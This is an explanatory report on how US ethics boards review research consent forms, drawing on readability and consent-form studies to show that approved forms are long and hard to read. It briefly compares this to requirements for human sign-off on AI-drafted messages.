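# Ethics board review of consent forms and what it implies for human sign-off on AI-written messages

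## How a research consent form is written, reviewed and approved

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve most US research on people before it starts. Many other countries call it a research ethics committee. The board also approves the consent form, which describes the study to possible participants and which they sign to agree to take part. Boards have checked these forms for about half a century, and studies have repeatedly found the approved forms long and hard to read. That record is relevant now that some hospitals, companies and lawmakers want a person to approve AI-drafted text before anyone receives it. In both cases, someone other than the drafter approves a text before its readers see it.

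### The boards and their powers

Scientists, ethicists and politicians wrote protections for research subjects in the 1970s and 1980s in response to abuses. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) quotes an *AMA Journal of Ethics* article that names two. In the Tuskegee study, federal researchers withheld treatment from poor African American men with syphilis to watch the disease progress. At Willowbrook, an institution for mentally disabled children, researchers deliberately infected residents with hepatitis. Both scandals were about what researchers did to people rather than how consent forms were written.

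In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted a shared set of these protections, known as the Common Rule. It governs research that federal agencies conduct or fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the Common Rule stayed almost unchanged until a 2017 revision, which institutions had to follow from January 21, 2019. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar regulations of its own for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them. A federally funded drug trial can fall under both sets of rules.

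HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may provide information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can call in outside specialists, who do not vote. The membership rules do not require anyone trained in writing for the public.

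The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that there are about 2,300 US boards. Most are at universities. Others are independent, meaning that they don't belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research. Independent boards' share of reviews of research on certain investigational drugs rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021.

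A board can approve a study, require changes before it approves, or refuse. It must give its decision in writing, and if it refuses, it must state its reasons and let the researcher respond. Approval takes a majority of the members present at a meeting, and at least one nonscientist must attend. The chair or one experienced member can review minor changes and many low-risk studies alone, through a faster process called expedited review. That reviewer can approve or require changes, but only the full board can refuse.

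The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not let one go ahead without the board's approval. The board can also suspend a study if researchers depart from its requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. It can waive consent altogether if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.

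### One form's path

A hypothetical drug company wants to test a new blood-pressure pill at 20 hospitals, partly with federal money. The company is the sponsor, meaning that it initiates the trial and is responsible for it. Its staff write the protocol (the detailed plan of the study) and a draft consent form. Each hospital has its own consent form template containing boilerplate (standard wording it inserts in every form, such as text on privacy or injury), so someone has to merge the company's draft with each hospital's template.

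*Consent Builder* (Sward, Enriquez and colleagues, 2022) describes how laborious the merging gets. A trial that enrolls both adults and children at 20 sites needs 60 documents, because each site has a consent form for adults, a permission form for parents and an assent form for children. Providing them in Spanish as well brings the total to 120, and staff must keep them all consistent whenever the study changes. The team built software that divides the form into two parts. The lead site writes a description of the science, which is identical at every site, and each site then adds its own contacts and local wording.

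Hospitals still asked for edits. In the team's experience, many of the requests reflected taste or protected the institution from liability more than they protected participants. Sward and colleagues don't count them, so this is an impression, but it comes from a team whose software had produced more than 1,238 documents for 13 studies.

The merged form goes to the board along with the protocol. Reviewers work through a checklist of required content and send back the changes they want. For the blood-pressure pill, they might ask the company to add a side effect that appears in the protocol but not the form, or to replace "syncope" with "fainting." The rule also explicitly lets boards require information beyond the legal list when they judge that it would meaningfully add to participants' protection. That section does not mention removing text, but boards can require this under their general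 power to require changes. Once the board approves the form, researchers must return to it before making any changes, except to remove an immediate danger to participants.

A research nurse then sits down with the patient, without the board present. According to Sward and colleagues, nurses typically read the form aloud word for word, so the approved wording does reach the patient. The board's file does not record how fast the nurse reads, what the patient asks, what the nurse improvises in reply, or whether the patient feels able to say no. The Common Rule lets a board observe the consent process or send someone to observe it, but approval does not depend on this. At the end, the patient signs and dates the form to confirm that they received and understood the information. The signature is decent evidence that the patient was handed the form, but much weaker evidence that they understood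 it.

### What the form must contain

The Common Rule has nine basic elements, which researchers must give every participant unless the board waives or alters the requirement:

- a statement that this is research, with its purpose, its expected duration, its procedures, and which of those are experimental
- reasonably foreseeable risks and discomforts
- benefits that the participant or others can reasonably expect
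- other treatments or procedures that might suit the participant
- how far the researchers will keep records confidential
- for studies of more than minimal risk, whether compensation and medical treatment are available after an injury
- whom to contact with questions or about an injury
- that taking part is voluntary, and that refusing or leaving carries no penalty
- whether researchers might strip the names from data or samples and reuse them in later studies

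Nine more elements apply "when appropriate." They cover currently unforeseeable risks, reasons researchers might remove a participant, extra costs, what happens when a participant withdraws, a promise to pass on important new findings, the approximate number of participants, commercial profit from samples, the return of individual results, and whole genome sequencing.

A board can check in a minute whether a form has a sentence on confidentiality, but the rule's broader requirements are harder to check. The form must use language the participant can understand, include what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, and not ask anyone to give up legal rights. As a whole, it must help people see why they might or might not want to join, rather than just list isolated facts. The rule sets no page limit or maximum reading grade level (the school year that a formula assigns to a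 text) for these requirements, and it doesn't require testing the form on actual readers. Board members use their own judgment, and they have usually had more schooling than many of the people who will sign.

The 2017 revision tried to address the length of consent forms by regulating how they begin. A form must now open with a key information section, a "concise and focused" presentation of the information most likely to help someone decide whether to take part, organized to aid comprehension. HHS and FDA suggested how to write this section in a joint draft of March 2024, *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent*. They recommend keeping it to a few pages at most and putting the most common and most serious risks on its first page if possible. The section need not mention every required element. They suggest that researchers could ask prospective participants which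 facts matter most to them, and could use pictures or video. They also think repeating key facts later in the form can help readers, which is sensible but makes the form longer.

The guidance is still a nonbinding draft. The Common Rule makes the requirement binding, but FDA has only proposed adding the same words to its own regulations. So a company that funds a drug trial entirely with its own money has no federal duty to open the consent form this way.

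The freedom that the agencies offer may be less useful than it looks, because a local board still has to approve the form. Cooksey, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative assessment of proposed visual key information pages for informed consent*, showed sample pages with icons, boxes and short sentences to 40 researchers, board staff and members, and community partners at three academic centers. Most liked the pages, but several doubted that a board would accept them. One interviewee who both ran studies and worked with a board predicted that "the IRB is going to say no." Another, from a board, wanted to approve such pages but found them technically harder to review. The interviews collected opinions about mock-ups and did not test whether the pages helped anyone understand a study better.

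### One board for many hospitals, and the rules in force

If each of the 20 hospitals in the pill trial sent the form to its own board, the company could receive 20 sets of edits. For that reason, the Common Rule now requires US institutions that work together on a federally funded study to rely on a single board. Exceptions apply when a law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, or when the funding agency documents that a single board does not suit the study. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, has had a similar policy since 2016.

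When a single board reviews a study, each hospital still checks it against state law and its own policies. Sward and colleagues note that hospitals unsure about the system sometimes repeat the full review and then edit their copies of the form, which brings back the inconsistencies that a single board was meant to remove.

For privately funded drug and device trials, by contrast, the FDA regulation now in force lets institutions share one board's review but does not require it (reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Cooperative research*). FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed to make sharing compulsory, with some exceptions. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that HHS renewed the plan in June 2026 as part of an effort to speed up US clinical trials, and that FDA's single-board rule remains a proposal.

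The Common Rule may change again. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a revision the department is considering, which would widen exemptions for low-risk research and lighten the handling of trivial protocol changes. Gill, whose newsletter strongly opposes the plan, reported that HHS had not published a proposed text as of September 20, 2026. The 2017 revision remains in force until HHS finalizes a new one.

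### What review might improve

People who ask whether review "works" can mean at least four things by it. The pill trial supplies an invented example of each.

| Result | Example in the pill trial | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate text | The draft puts the risk of liver injury at 1 in 1,000. The protocol has 1 in 100, and the board makes the company correct the form. | Compare the form with the protocol |
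| Readable text | The company replaces "hepatotoxicity" with "liver damage" at the board's request. | Apply a readability formula, or ask readers to rate the text |
| Comprehension | A patient who has read the form knows that the pill might be a placebo. | Question readers afterwards |
| Better decisions or less harm | A patient with liver disease recognizes the danger, declines, and avoids an injury. | Follow what people choose and what happens to them |

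An improvement in one row does not always lead to an improvement in the next. Correcting the liver figure makes the form more accurate but no easier to read. Plain wording doesn't help a patient who signs without reading, so researchers who test shorter forms have to question readers as well as score the form's readability. Even a patient who understands everything may enroll against their own interest, out of desperation or to please a doctor.

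GAO found that HHS and FDA inspect boards to see whether they follow the regulations, but that neither had assessed how well board review protects people. This is hard to assess partly because nobody has a validated measure of a board's effectiveness. After GAO's criticism, HHS met with experts about how to build one, but it adopted no new approach. Inspections are also few. The HHS office responsible aimed for three or four routine ones a year, and FDA averaged 133 a year between fiscal 2010 and 2021.

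A board also judges more than the consent form. Before it approves a study, it must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained, and that the selection of participants is fair. Where appropriate, it also looks at safety monitoring and privacy. Only two of the seven main criteria concern consent. A board that makes the company lower the dose of its pill, or that turns the trial down, may prevent more injury than any rewording of the form could. A study of consent forms would not detect this, and a trial that was turned down has no signed forms to study. Poor forms are therefore evidence about only one part of a board's work.

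Human sign-off means that a person approves an AI draft before anyone sends or publishes it, and some laws now require it. It keeps the approval step of consent form review but drops most of the surrounding process. Suppose a patient writes to a clinic to ask whether to stop a blood thinner before having a tooth pulled. An AI system drafts a reply, and a clinician reads it, corrects or replaces it if necessary, and sends the final version. There is no committee and perhaps no checklist, and the clinician may have only a minute between appointments. The clinician also has some advantages over a board, because they can look up the patient's history, rewrite the text immediately, and answer if the patient writes back. The same four results are still possible. For example, the reply can give the right instruction in plain words, and the patient can still misread it and stop the drug on the wrong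 day.

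## How hard approved consent forms are to read

The Common Rule sets no maximum reading level, so many boards have set their own, usually 8th grade. Surveys mostly find that board templates and approved forms are written about two or three grades above that. The surveys agree fairly well, but most of them use the same readability formula, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

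That formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Microsoft Word calculates automatically. Microsoft's *About Flesch Kincaid Readability and level statistics* gives it as:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

So the score depends on the average length of the sentences and the average number of syllables in a word, and on nothing else. Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati (2003), in *Readability Standards for Informed-Consent Forms as Compared with Actual Readability*, collected wording that medical schools' boards offered to researchers. Two of their examples tell patients that joining a study is voluntary, and they score very differently:

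| | "Taking part in this study is your choice" | "You voluntarily consent to participate in this research investigation" |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 8 | 9 |
| Syllables | 10 | 22 |
| 0.39 × words per sentence | 3.12 | 3.51 |
| 11.8 × syllables per word | 14.75 | 28.84 |
| Grade, after subtracting 15.59 | 2.3 | 16.8 |

The extra word in the second sentence adds about 0.4 of a grade. The other 14 grades come from syllables, mainly in "voluntarily," "participate" and "investigation." Scores for single sentences vary widely, though. The next sentence in the easy template has 20 words and is about the patient's relations with doctors and the university. It and the sentence before it score about 5.9 together.

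The formula comes from the US Navy, which worried that sailors couldn't read their training manuals. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, took 18 passages from the manuals, averaging 170 words, and blanked out every fifth word. Each of 531 enlisted personnel tried to fill in the gaps in nine passages and took a standard reading test. The team assigned a passage to a grade if half of the people reading at that grade filled in at least 35 percent of the gaps correctly. It then calculated which weights for sentence length and syllables best predicted those grades.

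"Grade 8" therefore predicts only that about half of the people who read at an 8th-grade level will score at least 35 percent on a fill-in-the-blank test. That score is better than it sounds, since Kincaid and colleagues cite research that equates it with about 75 percent on a multiple-choice test.

The new formula was imprecise even on the Navy's own passages. A text on when to salute scored 9.3, although people reading at about grade 5.8 could manage it. A text on how rope is made scored 11.8 but in practice required a reading level of 16.1. Kincaid and colleagues thought such formulas were accurate only to within one grade, and these two results suggest that even that estimate was too generous.

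Averages over hundreds of forms are steadier than a score for one form, but averaging doesn't remove an error that always runs in the same direction, and scores for consent forms may well have one. The new formula gave grades about one to one and a half lower than the older formulas did, and the team thought this was partly because sailors were familiar with naval vocabulary. Most patients aren't familiar with the vocabulary of drug trials, so the formula could easily make consent forms look easier to read than they are.

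Other formulas give different grades. SMOG (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook) puts more weight on long words, and *Multiple Automated Health Literacy Assessments of Written Health Information* explains that it assumes a reader at the stated grade understands the whole text, a higher standard. Dodd, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the small print*, ran five formulas on the same 46 information leaflets for early-stage drug trials at a Liverpool research center. The mean grade was 9.9 on Flesch-Kincaid and 13.5 on SMOG. If a board asks for "8th grade" without naming a formula, researchers can choose between formulas whose results differ by several grades.

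### The boards' own templates

Paasche-Orlow and colleagues suspected that some of the difficulty came from the boards themselves, which give researchers templates and sample wording to copy. Between December 2001 and February 2002, they checked the websites of 123 US medical schools and found usable information on 114. Sixty-one schools set a grade-level limit, from 5th to 10th grade and most often 8th. Another 47 gave a description such as "simple lay language," and six gave no guidance. The team then scored the readability of the three largest blocks of sample text from each school.

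The text that schools gave researchers had a mean reading level of grade 10.6. Of the 61 schools with a numerical limit, only 8 percent met it, and on average their text exceeded the limit by 2.8 grades. A board that told researchers to write for 8th graders therefore typically gave them text close to an 11th-grade level.

The real grade levels were probably higher. The team's version of Word capped scores at grade 12, so it would have scored the "voluntarily consent" sentence as 12 rather than 16.8. As a check, the team applied the Fry formula, which also uses sentence length and syllables but goes up to grade 17, to a random subsample from 24 schools. The mean was 13.0, compared with 10.7 under Flesch-Kincaid for the same material. Later versions of Word don't seem to have the cap, since a 2025 survey that used Word reported scores as high as 15.2.

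A few schools did meet their own limits. The State University of New York's Downstate medical school asked for a 6th-grade reading level and supplied text at grade 5.8. The team also found 4th-grade wording for some required statements, such as "You don't have to be in this research study." For two others, on the lack of direct benefit and on removing someone from a study, the team had to simplify a passage to reach that level.

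The readability of a school's text was unrelated to its federal research funding or to local literacy, so there was no sign that boards adjusted their wording for local readers. Federal oversight was associated with easier text. The 52 schools where the Office for Human Research Protections, part of HHS, had opened an inquiry averaged a reading grade level of 10.2, compared with 10.9 elsewhere. The average was 9.8 where the inquiry came before the school posted its text.

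The timing fits the idea that federal pressure leads to plainer templates, and Paasche-Orlow and colleagues leaned toward that reading. But the office intervened where it saw signs that a school was breaking the rules, not at random, and those schools may have differed from the others in ways that also affect writing, such as the size of the board's staff. A school under investigation might also replace its managers and rewrite all its documents even if no official mentioned readability. The team scored each school only once, so it could not see whether a school's text became easier to read after an inquiry.

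In a repeat study, *Readability of Consent Form Templates*, Paasche-Orlow, Brancati and colleagues (2013) surveyed 106 medical school websites and found that the mean reading grade level had fallen from 10.6 to 9.8. More than two-thirds of the investigated schools had improved by at least half a grade, compared with fewer than half of the others. This is better evidence than the 2003 snapshot because it compares schools with their own past, but it isn't an experiment, and some schools improved just as much without being investigated.

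The average template improved slowly, by 0.8 grades in about a decade. At that rate, it would reach an 8th-grade reading level around 2035. Meanwhile, HIPAA, the US health privacy law, led schools to offer template wording that lets researchers use a patient's medical records. This new wording scored as particularly hard to read.

Templates have similar problems abroad, and a better Flesch-Kincaid score can hide them. Villafranca, Kereliuk and colleagues (2017), in *The Appropriateness of Language Found in Research Consent Form Templates*, analyzed templates from 94 boards in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The average Flesch-Kincaid score was less than one grade above 8th. The team also compared several features of the wording separately with school science texts. The sentences were short enough for 8th graders, partly because the templates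 contained many headings, bullet points and fragments. For the same readers, the words were about four grades too long, two grades too unfamiliar and thirteen grades too hard to picture.

That last number is only a rough estimate, because the school texts stopped at grade 12 and the team had to extrapolate well beyond them. But the direction is believable, since words like "participation," "entitled" and "confidentiality" don't bring much of an image to mind. Villafranca and colleagues also found that only 2 of the 22 boards with a numerical standard met it, and that boards with a standard wrote no more simply than boards without one.

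### The forms that boards approve

Researchers can simplify a template or add harder material to it, so the finished forms have to be surveyed separately. The largest survey, *Unveiling readability challenges* (Zai, Faro and Allison, 2024), covered 5,239 consent forms from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of clinical studies, for US studies that began between 2005 and 2024. The mean Flesch-Kincaid grade was 10.99 and the median 10.7. Ninety-one percent of the forms scored above 8th grade, and the average form was about 14 pages long.

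Over time, the share of forms written at a grade 10 reading level or above fell, while the share at grade 8 or above showed no clear trend. The hardest forms seem to be getting rarer, but not many more forms now meet the reading level that boards usually recommend.

The consent forms posted on the registry are not a random sample. Gelinas, Morrell and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found posted forms for only 102 trials, when the registry listed 2,535 federally funded treatment trials from the same period. The trials with posted forms differed from the wider group in size and stage. Zai and colleagues also used software to extract text from PDF files, and a table or list that loses its punctuation during extraction can produce an absurd score. They discarded the most obvious failures, but some of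 the remaining very high scores may still be errors. This is a reason to prefer the median, though it makes little difference here.

Smaller studies found similar reading levels. *Improving readability of informed consents for research at an academic medical institution* (Hadden, Prince and colleagues, 2018) scored 217 approved forms at one US institution and found a mean reading level of 10th grade. The 46 British leaflets studied by Dodd and colleagues had a mean Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.9. None met the recommended reading age of 11 (roughly US 5th grade), and the easiest suited readers of 13 or 14.

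The key information sections that now open many US forms are, on average, only slightly easier to read than the full forms. Gelinas and colleagues found these summaries in 76 of their 102 forms, with an average length of 1.3 pages. The summaries had an average SMOG grade of 9.6, compared with 10.0 for the full forms that contained them. Forty-two percent of the summaries scored at 8th grade or below, compared with 14 percent of the full forms, but 28 percent were harder to read than the form they introduced. None of the summaries contained a picture, and one in five left out the main reasons to join the study.

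Kato, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Readability of health research informed consent forms*, scored 266 forms that Tanzania's national ethics committee approved in 2020 and 2021. The median reading level was grade 10.1, and 89 percent of the forms scored above 8th grade. The forms were short, with a median of three pages and 832 words. Most were for studies other than clinical trials, and the 34 clinical trial forms were longer, with a median of 2,246 words. These results show that a committee can approve short forms that are still hard to read, although complaints about US consent forms usually treat length and difficulty as one problem.

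The Tanzanian study covers only the English versions, because the team had no software to score text in Kiswahili, the national language. Many participants would rely on the Kiswahili version. Kato and colleagues cite studies from Kenya, India and South Africa in which translated documents were harder to read than the English ones, so the Kiswahili versions may be no easier. Scoring text in another language would need a separate formula, because Flesch-Kincaid's weights come from American sailors reading English.

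### How well adults read

Whether grade 11 is too hard depends on who is reading. *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), from the federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), reports US results from an international survey of working-age adults. In 2023, 28 percent of US adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, up from 19 percent in 2017. Another 28 percent scored at Level 2, and 44 percent scored at Level 3 or above.

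The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes people at Level 1 as able to find information on a page, but only to answer simple, one-step questions with some guidance. Reading a consent form usually takes more than that. A patient who wants to know whether joining the blood-pressure trial will cost anything has to find the section on costs, work out which visits count as ordinary care, and consider what their insurance covers, all without anyone having marked the relevant lines.

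The survey's levels don't convert into school grades, so these figures can't show what share of adults could understand a grade 11 form. Older estimates come closer to showing this. In 2003, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues cited an estimate that almost half of US adults read at or below an 8th-grade level. Villafranca and colleagues put the share of adults with weak literacy at 42 to 53 percent across their six countries, which they said corresponds to roughly an 8th-grade level or lower. If that is roughly right, even a form that meets the usual standard is at or beyond the reading limit of about half of adults.

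People usually read three to five grades below the highest grade they completed, according to *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, guidance from the U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. By that rule, a high school graduate reads at a 7th- to 9th-grade level, and a form at grade 11 suits someone with two to four years of college. The mismatch between forms and readers is clearer still in Tanzania, where grade 10 corresponds to the fourth year of secondary school. Kato and colleagues report that only about a third of young people there completed secondary school in 2020.

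People who join trials are not a cross-section of working-age adults. Many patients with high blood pressure are retired, for example, and some participants are too ill or frightened to concentrate on a form they could otherwise read. A nurse who reads the form aloud spares weak readers the work of decoding it, but they still have to follow long sentences and unfamiliar terms, and it's harder to go back over a sentence when someone else is reading.

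### What the grade level leaves out

The formula takes no account of meaning or word order, so "Choice your is study this in part taking" gets the same 2.3 as the original sentence. It also treats every short word as easy. "You may be in the sham arm" has seven one-syllable words and scores about minus 1, which would put it below kindergarten level. To understand it, a patient has to know that an arm is one of the groups in a trial and that the sham group gets a fake treatment. Medicine has many short words like these ("stent," "graft," "dose"), which is one reason Paasche-Orlow and colleagues thought their scores underestimated the difficulty of medical text.

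Layout can distort the score in the other direction. The Government of Canada's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* notes that formulas measure a sentence from one period to the next, so a bulleted list without periods counts as one long sentence. Ten side effects of five words each would become a 50-word sentence. If that list were the whole text, the missing periods would add about 17.5 grades, even though patients would find the list easier to use than a paragraph. Dodd and colleagues removed headings and tables before scoring, whereas Zai and colleagues ran software over whole files, and this difference alone could lead two careful teams to score the same form differently.

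A form's total length doesn't affect its Flesch-Kincaid grade, because both inputs to the formula are averages. The British leaflets and the Tanzanian forms have almost the same grade, but the average British leaflet has 8,426 words, about ten times as many as the median Tanzanian form. At 240 words a minute, the US reading speed that Kato and colleagues use, the British leaflet takes 35 minutes to read and the Tanzanian form takes three and a half.

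Emanuel and Boyle (2021), in *Assessment of Length and Readability of Informed Consent Documents*, also reported a mean reading time of 35 minutes for the consent forms of four major COVID-19 vaccine trials. All four forms scored above a 9th-grade reading level. Emanuel and Boyle showed that such forms could be cut by more than half and brought down to a 7th- or 8th-grade level, so the science of a vaccine trial doesn't by itself require a form that long or difficult.

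A writer can get a better readability score without making the text any clearer. Kincaid and colleagues noticed in 1975 that cutting sentences in two is fairly simple and lowers the grade immediately. For example, this warning for the blood-pressure trial scores 7.6: "Stop taking ibuprofen, because with the study drug it may harm your kidneys." "Stop taking ibuprofen. The study drug may harm your kidneys" scores 5.2, but patients can no longer tell from it that the danger comes from combining the two drugs. *Toolkit Part 7*, which Jeanne McGee wrote for the federal agency that runs Medicare, warns that imposing a grade-level requirement can do harm, and problems like this are one good reason to take that warning seriously.

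AHRQ advises writers to treat a readability formula score of 10th grade or higher as a warning to recheck long words and sentences, but not to treat a low score as proof that the text is clear or that patients will understand it. Most approved consent forms would score at 10th grade or higher.

### Poor scores and the effect of review

The surveys of approved forms score only the final version, so they can't show that boards fail to make forms readable or even make them harder to read.

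Suppose the approved consent form for the blood-pressure pill reads at grade 11. The company's draft may have been at grade 13, and the board lowered it by two grades. Or the draft may have been at grade 9, and the board raised it by asking for more text on privacy and injuries. Or the board may have corrected only a phone number. A survey like Zai and colleagues' would count the form the same way in all three cases, as an approved form that misses the 8th-grade standard.

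There are few good examples of consent forms that no board has reviewed, which makes it hard to compare them with approved forms. Many of these examples come from low-risk work such as simple surveys, and they would probably be easier to read anyway because there is less to explain.

Comparing each draft with its approved version is better, and some researchers have done so, but this misses the board's influence on the draft itself. Researchers who submit a form know that the board will read it, so they may simplify it in advance, or paste in the board's own difficult template because that seems the safest way to get approval.

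The evidence on templates comes closest to tracing difficult wording back to the boards, because boards published the templates. Templates also seem to affect how readable approved forms are. After Hadden and colleagues introduced a plain-language template at their institution, the mean reading level of approved forms fell from 10th grade to 7th within a year. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed, but three grades is a big change by the standards of this field. The template changed the text researchers started with, not how closely the board read what they submitted, and a board could do well at supplying templates but badly at reviewing forms, or the reverse.

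A change that helps patients can make the readability score worse. If the draft for the blood-pressure pill leaves out the risk of liver damage, the board should insist on a paragraph about it, and that paragraph will probably contain some long words.

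## What review does to a form's length, accuracy and wording

When a board makes researchers add a missing risk, the consent form becomes more accurate and longer. *The Evolution of Consent Forms for Research* (Albala, Doyle and Appelbaum, 2010) found both changes in 25 years of one board's files. But researchers who compare forms before and after review by a hospital's own board find that the forms get longer and harder to read, and that many gain new errors.

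### One department's forms, 1978 to 2002

The board served one department of a major academic medical center. Albala and colleagues took every third protocol from every third year of its files, which gave them 215 approved studies with consent forms. Albala then sorted the worst risk in each protocol, and the worst risk in its consent form, into categories such as "minimal discomfort" and "potentially life-threatening condition." A study counted as a mismatch if the two risks fell into different categories.

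In more than 54 percent of the 1978 studies, the consent form and the protocol described different levels of risk, but no study from 1999 on had this mismatch. In 45 of the 52 mismatches that Albala found, the form described a milder risk than the protocol did, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

Some early consent forms denied serious risks that the study protocols described. The protocol for a 1978 drug trial warned that depressed patients might become suicidal while taking the placebo, but the consent form told them "there is no risk." In a 1990 drug study, the protocol listed seizures and low platelet counts as rare side effects, but the form said the researchers anticipated no physical or psychological risks. A patient could have understood every word of either form and still not known about the danger. The disappearance of such forms is a success that a readability score would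 not measure.

The improvement may be larger than the figures show, because two documents counted as a match when neither mentioned risk. Many of the 1978 studies didn't mention risk in either document, although 11 of the 23 tested medications, which always have some risk of side effects.

The evidence comes from one department and one board, and Albala did all the coding without a second person to check it. The method also covers only the worst risk, so a form could name that one, leave out ten milder side effects, and still count as accurate. The team had the impression that mismatches in lesser risks declined too, but didn't count them.

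It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from review. The same board had approved the 1978 forms with the protocols in its files, and federal regulations already required a description of foreseeable risks, yet this did not prevent the "no risk" form. Albala and colleagues suggest that federal oversight became more extensive, that board members gained experience, and that lawsuits and press coverage of research scandals made everyone more careful. Researchers may also have learned to write better drafts. The study has no unreviewed forms for comparison, so it can't separate these explanations.

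Meanwhile, the average form grew from less than a page in the 1970s, when forms were often only a paragraph or two, to over 4.5 pages by the mid-1990s. The team puts the growth at 1.5 pages per decade, although these averages imply about two.

Forms of two pages or less had mismatches 43 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for longer forms. The short forms were mostly the old ones, however, so other changes between 1978 and 2002 could explain the difference. Forms also kept getting longer after the mismatches had disappeared, so better disclosure of the main risk can't explain all the extra pages.

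### Length from the 1970s to the present

Other studies also found that consent forms grew longer. Albala and colleagues cite a study by Baker and Taub, who found that the average form at a Veterans Administration hospital nearly doubled in length between 1975 and 1982. LoVerde, Prochazka and Byyny (1989), in *Research consent forms*, examined 88 forms from the Veterans Administration hospital in Denver and found that they were 58 percent longer than in 1982 and no easier to read. In Australia, Beardsley, Jefford and Mileshkin (2007), in *Longer consent forms for clinical trials compromise patient understanding*, reported that the median form grew from seven pages in 2000 to 11 in 2005, far faster than forms grew in Albala's department.

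A change in the law can lengthen forms quickly. Ménoni, Lucas and colleagues (2010), in *The Readability of Information and Consent Forms in Clinical Research in France*, collected 275 approved forms from four public research centers. The median length rose by a third, from 1,149 words before France's new research law took effect in 2006 to 1,529 words afterward, while the readability score hardly changed. The year of approval made no difference on its own, which suggests that the law, rather than a gradual trend, lengthened the forms. But the mix of studies could have changed at the same time, and forms for industry trials were more than twice as long as the others.

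Emanuel and Boyle found that the consent forms for four COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged 21.8 pages and 8,333 words. The privacy sections averaged 1,866 words, compared with 1,074 for the risk sections, and were about two grade levels harder to read. All four privacy sections contained irrelevant material, and none seemed to have been tailored to a vaccine study.

Many volunteers would have wanted to know whether people in the placebo group would get the vaccine if it worked. Yet only one of these four long forms touched on this, and only indirectly. Emanuel and Boyle's own rewrite is only 2,960 words long, but they don't report testing whether a board would approve it.

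Comparing page counts from different studies is risky because margins and type sizes vary. Sharp (2004), in *Consent documents for oncology trials*, found an average of 10.8 pages and 2,709 words, or about 250 words per page. *The Contents and Readability of Informed Consent Forms for Oncology Clinical Trials* reports that forms from 262 cancer trials averaged 10.5 pages and 3,982 words. The second set has slightly fewer pages but almost 50% more words. The COVID-19 forms have twice as many pages as Sharp's and three times as many words. Sharp recommended a limit of 1,250 words, reasoning that people are unlikely to read a form much longer than that.

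Evidence from the past few years is patchier. Gelinas and colleagues studied posted consent forms from federally funded trials that began in 2019 or later. Forms with a key information section averaged 12.6 pages, and forms without one averaged 9.9. The section takes up only 1.3 pages, so it can't explain the whole 2.7-page difference. Drug trials included the section more often than trials of behavioral treatments did, and drugs probably need more explanation anyway.

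The forms in Zai and colleagues' much larger collection averaged 14 pages, but their length varied widely. The standard deviation was 13 pages, even after the team excluded files of more than 100 pages, many of which contained whole protocols. David Gerber, a cancer specialist quoted in Relias Media's *Researchers focus on readability of informed consent forms*, says it is "not unusual" for cancer trial forms to exceed 25 pages.

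Some recent forms are shorter. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026) analyzed 114 forms, found in June 2025, for trials that involved AI. Most had fewer than 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes of reading, but were still hard to read. None of these recent studies repeats an earlier count at the same institution, as LoVerde's team did in Denver, so they can't show whether the typical form is still getting longer.

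### The same form before and after local review

Trials that run at many hospitals are a better test of review, because every hospital adapts the same central consent form. Researchers can compare that form with the approved versions and count the differences.

In *The effects of local review on informed consent documents*, Burman, Breese and colleagues (2003) compared consent forms before and after local review for two tuberculosis trials at 25 sites. The approved forms had a median of 46.5 changes per form. Of the changes, 85.2 percent did not affect the meaning, and 11.2 percent introduced an error. Sixty-six percent of the approved forms had at least one error, and the average reading level rose by 0.9 grades.

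If those two categories don't overlap, fewer than 4 percent of the changes altered the meaning without introducing an error. Even if all of these were improvements, new errors outnumbered them by about three to one. The errors also seem to cluster at certain sites. At a rate of 11.2 percent, the 46 changes in a typical form would produce about five errors, yet a third of the forms had none.

For example, suppose the central form for the blood-pressure pill correctly tells patients that the company will pay for all study visits. One hospital replaces that paragraph with its standard wording, which says that patients or their insurers pay for "routine care." The new paragraph is grammatical and familiar to the hospital's lawyers, but it is wrong for this trial.

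Ravina, Deuel and colleagues studied a Parkinson's disease trial with 42 sites, 37 of which used their own boards. According to Check (2021), in *Literature Review*, their 2010 paper reports an average of 5.2 changes to the consent form per site. That is far below Burman's 46.5, largely because Ravina's team counted only changes that altered the meaning. About 15 percent of Burman's changes did that, or roughly seven per form, so the two counts of such changes are close.

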